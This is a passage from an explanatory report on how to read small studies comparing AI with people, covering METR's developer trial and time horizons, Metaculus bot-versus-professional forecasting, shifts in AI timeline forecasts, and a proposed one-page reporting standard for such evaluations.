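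0.517 × (−0.494) + 0.483 × 0.174 = −0.171, or about 16% shorter.

After the same trial, then, a forecaster could expect either a slowdown or a fairly useful speedup, depending on an assumption the trial can't test. A larger trial of the same kind would hardly help, since even with no sampling error the estimate would be 15% shorter instead of 16%. A trial in a different setting would help much more.

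The assumed standard deviation of 0.3 between settings may be too small. The results of the Copilot trial, the Google trial and METR's trial, in logs, were −0.82, −0.24 and 0.17, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Using 0.5 instead would leave the estimate at 27% shorter, though three trials are very few and they tested different AI tools. On the other hand, the economists missed by more than two of the assumed standard deviations, which suggests that a forecaster who agreed with them was too confident. Doubling the forecaster's own uncertainty to 0.6, while keeping 0.3 between settings, gives an estimate of about 3% longer. The economists were also predicting the result of METR's trial, so using their number as a view of AI in general is a simplification.

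People have used METR's 2025 trial to discount later evidence of speedups. In the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, a commenter responds to an Anthropic report in which the median heavy user of its AI said it had made them twice as productive. The commenter writes "I basically just don't believe it" and cites METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That finding is a good reason to distrust the size of a self-reported gain, but the trial can't show that a later model produces no gain.

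METR (2026) made more limited use of its earlier research when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May. It judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately and partly because of the survey's sample size and wording.

### Six rounds of professionals against bots

Metaculus has repeatedly compared professional forecasters with the best bots, so its results can show change over time. The table gives the bots' score in each round with its confidence interval. The first four intervals come from Metaculus' report on the second quarter of 2025, and the fifth comes from its report on spring 2026. The last is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

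| Season | Bots relative to professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four rounds show that professionals were better than bots, but not whether the bots were catching up. Metaculus pointed out that the true score could have been −15 throughout. The improvement by spring 2026 is much clearer, at 18.8 points with an interval of roughly 10 to 28.

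The 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions, and later rounds added numerical and multiple-choice questions. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the bots improved on every type, so the added types don't explain the improvement. On yes-or-no questions, for example, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5.

The bots may have been improving even though their gap with the professionals wasn't shrinking. Metaculus kept entering a bot based on GPT-4o, which came 4th of 55 in the first round and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. If that bot stayed about the same, the others must have got better. The professionals may have improved too, and they said learning to work as a team had helped them. Rankings are a rough guide, though, because they depend on who enters and because Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt.

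The statistical tie in summer 2026 describes only the best bots, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

Even this series is hard to extrapolate. The gap shrank by about 20 points between mid-2025 and summer 2026, and another year at that rate would put the bots 20 points ahead. But the latest change was only one point, which could easily be chance, so progress relative to the professionals may have slowed.

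A single tournament provides even less evidence. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it. The Cup is the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 20 August, according to de Neufville, a bot led with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and AI held five of the top ten places.

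If ten people and ten bots were equally good, a bot would win such a contest half the time, and adding bots would raise that chance without making any of them better. The Cup shows that the best bots can now beat a strong field, but it gives little evidence of how fast they reached that level.

### Time horizons

Many forecasts use another series, METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually spends much less time working on those tasks than the expert does.

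METR pays people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours count as four. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a two-hour horizon and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

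The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and applied to real work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take humans a month.

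A month of work is roughly 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings from 110 minutes. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, those doublings would take 46 months at seven months each, which is early 2029. At four months each, they would take 26 months, which is mid-2027.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and also found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

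### The few people behind the long tasks

The newest models' time horizons depend on the longest tasks, where the human baseline is weakest. METR has fewer of these tasks, and their human times are more often expert estimates than measurements. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR now warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

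*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for tasks that few people had attempted or that nobody had completed. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. If that factor is one standard deviation, the typical time for a task that one person finished in 10 hours might be from 2 to 51 hours. With times from four people, the range would be about 4 to 23 hours.

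The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. But the trend would be wrong if the error changed with task length. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times on those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert's, and the true horizons would have grown faster than METR's estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

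The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes, so the unevenness affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

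*BRIDGE* (2026) objects that each new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take. That becomes very expensive when a single task takes weeks.

In answering common objections, METR mostly agrees that its measure is narrow. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project, so METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because most work is messier and harder to score than METR's tasks. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. METR tells those who doubt the exponential curve that it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that test used models released up to March 2025, before much of the recent acceleration.

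*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time as four months and says that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are first results, so they show that models are currently weak at these tasks but not how quickly they are improving.

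### Forecasts that moved after one result

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

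Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time means doubling every two months. But the new model's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the five hours were exact, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and her conclusion was reasonable mainly because the result followed a long series of earlier ones.

The same successor, Claude Opus 4.6, affected a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. He had thought that AI would need a three-year horizon before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but he reduced that to one year. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median moved from late 2029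 to mid-2028, so other evidence must have contributed.

A model release can also make a forecast more cautious. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jumps.

### The November 2026 forecasts

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was looking for alternatives to extrapolating time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether the trend should speed up. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, by estimating how long the speedup's excess over 1 takes to double. A rise in the speedup from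 1.5 to 2 would be one doubling, because the excess grows from 0.5 to 1.

This method can't start from METR's first trial. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup of 0.84, so the excess over 1 is negative and has no doubling time. The same developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would be a speedup of 1.25, and the method could start from that. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether it uses measured or self-reported effects.

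In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Their biggest single source was a METR report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not a comparison of AI with people.

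METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Before October 2025, a combined benchmark score for the company's models rose by about 15 points a year. Afterwards it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The public version left out much of the supporting evidence.

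Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72, where 0.8 is AI's share and 1.9 is METR's central estimate. METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would give 1.08, and its highest, 2.9, would give 2.52. If AI's share were 40% instead of 80%, the central estimate would give 1.36.

Under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November was less than 4%. If METR's report was ten times as likely to appear with a real acceleration as without one, a 4% chance would rise to about 29%. If it was 50 times as likely, the chance would rise to 68%. A surprising estimate that includes a guess needs strong support, though Lifland and colleagues had other evidence and may have been right to conclude that their model was wrong.

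When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match the 1.7 in November, its median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the model to match an estimate of 1.2 in May, because the May figure implied slower growth than the model usually produced. Most of their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The mid-2028 date came from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic.

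Other people revised their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published the same month, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. When several forecasters react to one report, their agreement adds much less evidence than it seems to.

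### Slower readings of the same trend

Progress can accelerate for reasons that don't last. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed an earlier burst of progress at Anthropic and doubted that AI had sped up the company's researchers enough to explain it. Another possible explanation was that the new model, Claude Mythos, was about five times larger than its predecessor. A larger model could cause a single jump, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep raising the rate of progress.

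METR's data may contain both a jump and faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph behind the 1.9 figure and found that a jump at Mythos fitted quite well, as long as progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the graph has so few models, some of them apparently versions of the same one.

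In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend at four months per doubling, it would lag the benchmark by only about 20 months. METR's own caveats give reason to expect some gap, because people inside a company know their projects and their work is messier than a benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, but four months is only one doubling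 on the fast trend, which is too short to establish a different rate.

Whether AI progress appears ahead of or behind a past forecast can depend on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, their group used METR's report to estimate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. That estimate covered one company and one effect, while the grading covered many quantitative predictions. AI could be behind the scenario on most of those measures and ahead on the one that matters most for what happens next, but the estimate that it is ahead depends heavily on METR's guess of 80%.

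## A standard for reporting and reading these studies

A hospital choosing a system and a forecaster estimating progress need mostly the same facts about a small study: which people and AI systems the researchers tested, when they tested them, and how uncertain the result is. Several reporting standards require some of these facts, but none covers all of them for a typical one-off comparison.

Most of the standards come from medicine. CONSORT lists what reports of randomised trials should contain. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI, each approved by at least 80% of a panel that included doctors, statisticians, journal editors and patients. DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical use of AI that supports decisions, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.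 The STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, notes that much of the evidence for diagnostic AI had appeared without such guidance. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop, tune or evaluate language models in health care, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

Three newer standards reach beyond clinical research. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for tests of a named language model on an applied task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials that give AI to some people and not to others.

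| Standard | Studies it covers | People and cases | Configuration and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI in health care | Who could take part; how researchers chose the AI's input data; what expertise users needed | Version of the AI and any change during the trial; dates of recruitment and follow-up |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical use of decision support | Patients, and the clinicians who use the system | Version of the system |
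| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of AI | Patients or data, and the standard for a correct diagnosis | The AI test itself |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in health care | Sources and handling of data | Tuning, prompts, outputs and updates |
| CHART | Health advice from chatbots | Source of the questions; choice of sample size | Model identifier, access route, prompts and query dates |
| STREAM | Developers' tests of chemical and biological abilities | Number and type of questions; recruitment and performance of the human baseline | Exact model version, safety measures, elicitation and number of runs |
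| VERSIO-AI | Tests of a named language model on an applied task | Presence and type of any comparison group | Exact model, reasoning mode, tools, prompts and number of runs; test dates |
| The 33 guidelines | Randomised trials of people with and without AI | Population, expertise, experience with AI and sample size | Model version, settings and prompts; study period |

### What falls between them

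These standards are a poor fit for many of the best-known comparisons. The emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues was not a randomised trial, so neither CONSORT-AI nor the 33 guidelines apply to it. STARD-AI fits better because the study measured diagnostic accuracy, but it wouldn't help somebody comparing AI with lawyers or programmers.

VERSIO-AI covers all of these fields, but only one of its 13 items concerns the comparison group. A paper could meet that item by naming "two internists" without saying whether they could look anything up, a condition that made a clear difference in Microsoft's study. STREAM has much better requirements for a human baseline, including reporting how researchers recruited participants and elicited their best performance. It applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly simple to extend to other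 subjects.

CONSORT-AI requires studies to report the model's version, and TRIPOD-LLM covers prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore go too far when they argue that the medical standards leave out the details that determine which AI system a study tested, such as the model's exact version, its reasoning mode and the prompt. But CONSORT-AI dates from 2020, before chatbots were common, and it suits them poorly. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; not the Ko and colleagues who audited 159 medical papers) checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. The requirement to describe how researchers handled poor-quality input applied to 72 of the reports, and none met it fully.

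Ko and colleagues explain that the item was meant for inputs like blurred scans, whereas in 73 of the 74 reports the AI was a language model that received text written during the trial. The item could still be useful in a different form. In the Oxford study of people consulting chatbots, the poor-quality inputs were messages that left out an important symptom. Bean and colleagues counted these messages in a sample of conversations, and other chatbot trials could do the same.

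CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. Only 20 of the 74 reports included it.

### How long a claim stays current

None of the eight standards sets a time for repeating a study. Iacono proposes a way to set one, based on the distinction between a model's age and a claim's currency, which is how far the evidence still supports the claim after the technology has changed.

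He sorts claims into four groups. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI can't do are the most sensitive to a new model. Claims about how a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, can change whenever the company alters it. Patterns of error vary in how long they last, because a new model may make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether patients trust a chatbot's advice, often last longer, though they too can depend on what the AI was able to do.

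Iacono recommends six practices:

- State which kind of claim the paper makes.
- Record the exact system and the dates of the test.
- When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and how they might affect the conclusion.
- If the claim is both important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance and run them on a successor.
- Publish any update as a dated addition, leaving the original analysis as it was.
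- Name a date or event that should prompt a review, and write the result in the past tense, with the model and date attached.

Writing results in the past tense is the easiest of these and may do the most good. "GPT-4o got 68% right in September 2024" will always be true if the test was sound, but "language models get 68% right" can become false within months.

Iacono applied the rules to his own paper, which he wrote in two days with the help of an OpenAI model. He could give the model's name but not its exact version, because ChatGPT didn't show it. He set the next review for July 2027 at the latest. He didn't repeat anything on a newer model because his results were counts taken from published papers, which a newer model would not have changed. This decision shows why he sorts claims by type. He acknowledges that the framework is untested, and nobody knows whether two researchers would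 sort the same claim into the same group.

### A one-page minimum report

A small study needs a shorter reporting form than a clinical trial does. The nine items below would fit on one page. "New" marks an addition to the existing standards.

| What to report | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question and the intended claim | A test of what a model can do needs different conditions from a test of what users get | CONSORT-AI, VERSIO-AI, Iacono |
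| 2. The number of separate cases and their source | Repeated answers add no cases, and unusually hard or tidy cases can favour one side | STREAM, CHART; counting cases and answers separately is new |
| 3. The number of people, how the researchers chose and paid them, and what they could use | The human score can change as much as the AI's | STREAM, the 33 guidelines; fixed entries for pay and permitted resources are new |
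| 4. The exact model, settings and tools, and the test dates | Readers can't otherwise tell what the result describes | VERSIO-AI, CHART |
| 5. Results for at least three reasonable prompts, including the lowest and highest | A single prompt may be unusually good or bad | New, though STREAM requires results under alternative conditions |
| 6. The difference, its interval, and the difference the study had the power to detect | "No significant difference" means little without them | The 33 guidelines |
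| 7. Severe errors on each side, under a definition set in advance | The more accurate side can do more harm | CONSORT-AI requires an analysis of the AI's errors; the same count for people is new |
| 8. A conclusion that names the people, cases, model and period | Later accounts tend to drop whatever the conclusion leaves out | The 33 guidelines, VERSIO-AI |
| 9. A date or event after which somebody should repeat the test | Readers need to know when to stop relying on the result | Iacono |

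Testing three prompts is enough to reveal a result that depends heavily on one of them, though not to measure how much wording matters in general. Where participants write their own prompts, as in most trials, researchers should publish a sample of those prompts instead.

The count of severe errors will usually be too small to interpret, since a study of 76 cases may find one or none. It is still worth reporting because later reviews can add the counts together. Twenty such studies would include 1,520 cases. If all used the same definition and none found a severe error, the true rate on similar cases would probably be below 0.2%.

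*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for a study's conclusion, with blanks for the population, the kind of access to AI, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the study period. If researchers can't fit their claim into that sentence, the claim probably goes further than their evidence. A comparison of AI alone with people needs slightly different wording, because no participants are given access to AI.

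A good conclusion can be plain. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on 61 questions about a common vaginal infection. It says its findings apply to responses from a five-day period and warns that they "do not establish stable model rankings".

### The form filled in for one trial

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which gave half of its physicians GPT-4, was careful, and most of the form is easy to complete for it.

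| Item | Entry | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and claim | Does access to GPT-4 improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases? | Yes |
| 2. Cases | Six unpublished vignettes from a 1994 study; 244 completed cases | Yes |
| 3. People | 50 American physicians, both residents and seniors; $100 to $200 each; usual resources, with or without GPT-4 | Yes |
| 4. Configuration and date | GPT-4, over one month in late 2023; physicians wrote their own prompts | Partly: the name "GPT-4" covers several releases |
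| 5. Several prompts | For GPT-4 alone, one prompt, which the researchers refined and then ran three times | No |
| 6. Difference | 2 points higher with GPT-4 (−4 to 8); more than 80% power to detect 8 points | Yes |
| 7. Severe errors | One overall score for diagnostic reasoning | No |
| 8. Scope | Physicians like these, six written cases, GPT-4 as it was in late 2023 | Yes |
| 9. Retest | None set | No |

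For the last item, the release of GPT-4's successor would have been a natural trigger for a retest. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the retest would have been due about five months before the paper came out.

Some of the other gaps are easier to fill now than others. If the physicians' answers still exist, graders could count the dangerous mistakes in them. Testing more prompts requires the original model, and OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4's retirement for October 2026. In 2023, running three extra prompts on six vignettes and marking the answers would have taken perhaps an afternoon.

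With those entries, the trial's main result still fits in one sentence, though a longer one than "AI doesn't help doctors": "Among 50 American physicians working on six written cases in late 2023, access to GPT-4 changed diagnostic scores by an estimated 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), compared with usual resources alone."

### Questions for readers and journalists

Most readers will never see a completed form. They can get a long way with a few questions:

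- Did the AI work alone, or did people use it?
- Which model was it, and when did the researchers test it?
- Who were the people, and what were they allowed to look up?
- How many separate cases were there, and by how many did the winner lead?
- Could chance explain the lead?
- Which side made the more dangerous mistakes?
- Who paid for the study, and do they sell the product?
- Has anybody repeated it with a newer model?

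The methods section usually answers the questions about people and cases. A journalist may have to write to the researchers to ask about dangerous mistakes and repeats. If the researchers didn't check, that is useful to report.

The Slashdot headline "In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors" misdescribes both the test and the doctors. A correct version is only one word longer: "AI outscores two internists at diagnosing 76 emergency patients from their records."

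The opening sentence can then give the numbers: "Working from the triage notes, OpenAI's o1 model listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors, but its lead over the better doctor could be due to chance." A reader would still learn that the AI did well, but would be less surprised if a larger study found a smaller lead.

### Would researchers use it?

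Earlier checklists have a discouraging record. Of the 74 trial reports that Ko and colleagues examined, 9 cited CONSORT-AI and 46 cited no reporting guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out how the researchers had set up and prompted the model.

AI companies' reporting has been inconsistent too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three companies included several of the recommended details, but often for only some tests, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

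Following a checklist may help somewhat. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully met 64.0% of the applicable items, and the others 46.6%. This doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference, since careful researchers may be more likely to cite one. The improvement was also statistically clear for only two items, which cover access to the AI or its code and how people handled its input. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI were no better at describing the model's version, which 23% of all the reports did fully. (That figure comes from a strict test. A report had to say whether the version had changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one. Only two reports failed to name the model family.)

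Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that reporting is incomplete because researchers have to enter the same information again for every new form. They propose software that collects the details from existing sources and shows what is missing. They applied it to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had reported on the same thing, the outside group had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developer none. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents the software didn't collect, but readers would also have trouble finding them.

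Automatic collection could spare researchers from filling in much of item 4 by hand, but it can't recover information nobody recorded, such as what the doctors were paid.

Researchers disagree about whether a short form is worth having. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against a reduced version of its 33 guidelines because strength in one part of a study can't make up for a failure in another. For example, a large sample doesn't fix a trial in which the control group secretly used AI. Reuel and colleagues, however, accept partly completed records. Both positions make sense, since the first is about design and the second about reporting. Leaving out part of a trial's design can ruin the result, but a blank line in a report only leaves readers without that piece of information. A form with six of nine entries is therefore better than no form,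 as long as the blanks stay visible.

### Would strict rules block useful studies?

The significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims could make studies of experts harder to run. The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.4 with 80% power, a trial that gives each person one overall score needs about 334 people at the 0.005 threshold, compared with about 198 at 0.05. If the participants are physicians paid $200 each, the extra 136 would cost about $27,000, but finding them would be a bigger problem than the cost, particularly in a small specialty.

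The threshold is less rigid than it sounds, and the minimum report doesn't include one. The same guidelines recommend treating p-values as a continuous measure and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong", and they allow a looser threshold for direct replications. A study of 50 specialists could therefore report its estimate and interval and call the evidence suggestive.

Two smaller studies at the 0.05 threshold can also replace one larger study at 0.005. If there is no true difference, the chance that two independent trials both reach the 0.05 threshold in the same direction is 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125, or one in 800, compared with one in 200 for a false positive in a single trial at 0.005. The pair would need about 396 people instead of 334, and if the effect is real, both trials will detect it only 64% of the time. But the second team can use different cases and a newer model, so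 agreement between the trials is better evidence that the result holds beyond one set of cases and one model.

The other concern is that a team that spends three extra months on paperwork will publish results for a model that is three months older. The nine items shouldn't take that long, because researchers know most of the answers before they start, and the only additional testing is for the extra prompts. The full set of 33 guidelines is far more demanding, with shared data and code, live monitoring of data quality and independent checks. Those are reasonable for a trial that will decide whether millions of patients get a system, but they would probably stop anyone from running a comparison of one model with ten lawyers.

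Iacono suggests that researchers quickly post a dated preprint with the results and data, then publish a journal version that concentrates on the claims that should last. The Microsoft study followed roughly this path. Readers need to know which version a headline refers to, because the results can change between the two.

There is no good evidence that using any of these standards, including the nine items, leads to better decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its guidelines improves research. A journal could test the form by sending it to a random half of its authors and then asking readers of both groups' papers what each study tested.

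### Models that change without notice

Researchers sometimes cannot give an exact version number. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time. The model can also change from one question to the next. According to Iacono, Anthropic reported that requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards could go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone testing Fable 5 on questions about dangerous infections might therefore have tested both models without realising it.

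Researchers can still report what they saw. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* followed CHART in comparing five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan nutrition. It evaluates each product as it appeared to the user, and gives the access routes, dates and location of the queries. If researchers also save every answer, others can at least check the marking after the model is no longer available.

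Researchers can detect many silent changes to a model by running the same 20 cases at the beginning and end of the test period. If an update changes the answer in one case out of ten, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.9²⁰). Since a model's answers often vary even without an update, they should run the cases several times on each occasion to learn how much variation is normal. The check is unnecessary for a study that takes an afternoon, but it would add very little work or expense to a three-month trial.

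CONSORT-AI leaves out systems that keep learning after release, because Liu and colleagues knew of no real examples in health care at the time. Commercial chatbots also change after release when the company replaces the model, and the hospital may not find out. A hospital can insist on a contract that requires notice of changes, but a research team using an ordinary subscription can't.

### Shared cases, pooled experts and reruns

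Better reporting makes a small study easier to interpret but doesn't enlarge it, whereas teams could get a larger sample by cooperating. Suppose five hospitals each test the same model against two doctors on 76 of their own patients, with the same instructions and marking. Under the assumptions used earlier for the emergency study, each hospital's estimate of the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, while the average of the five has a margin of about 6 points (14/√5). No doctor does any extra work, and the patients come from five places instead of one. This works only if the hospitals agree on the rules beforehand, which is much easier than reconciling five different studies afterwards.

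The team could then keep the doctors' answers and compare each new model with them on the same 380 patients. Graders should mark the old and new answers together, without knowing which is which. The doctors' answers would eventually need replacing as doctors' training and habits change.

Public cases may leak into the training data of later models, but if the cases are private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair. An independent organisation could hold the cases, run each model on them, and publish which ones each model and doctor got right without publishing the cases. Readers could then compare the model and the doctors case by case.

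Rerunning everything on every new model would be wasteful, so Iacono's small set of chosen cases is a sensible compromise. He suggests including difficult cases and important failures, but a set made up mainly of the old model's failures will make almost any model look like an improvement. For example, a model that has a 67% chance of being right on every case, independently on each run, will get about 13 right when rerun on 20 cases it got wrong. Real errors repeat more often than that, so the effect would usually be smaller. Researchers should still include cases the old model got right and, if the old model is available, rerun it alongside the new one.

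Journals can enforce this most directly, by refusing to send a paper for review until the form is complete. Gringras and Salahshoor propose starting with three of their 13 items: the exact model, whether its reasoning mode was on, and the kind of claim the paper makes. The last separates claims about the best available AI from claims about a cheaper model or a particular product. They estimate that reporting all three would take about 500 characters, or two sentences.

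Gringras and Salahshoor's proposal is inconsistent about the test date. The separate VERSIO-AI specification calls for rejecting a paper that omits the model version or the test date, but the list of three items in their own paper doesn't include the date. They acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. The date should be on the list because a model can change under the same name, and a date takes little space to report.

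Editors don't need to check every submission by hand. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* tests whether language models can check trial reports against CONSORT-AI, which takes people a lot of time. Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a free web tool that, given a paper's identifier, shows how far the model tested in the paper was behind the best one. Such tools will make mistakes, so they are better for raising questions with authors than for rejecting papers.

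Enforcement could also hurt teams with little money. A rule that favours the newest models is harder to meet for a university group that relies on free access than for a company. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore want funders to pay for access to current models through research grants. The minimum report avoids part of the problem because it only requires researchers to state clearly which model they used, even if it is an old one.
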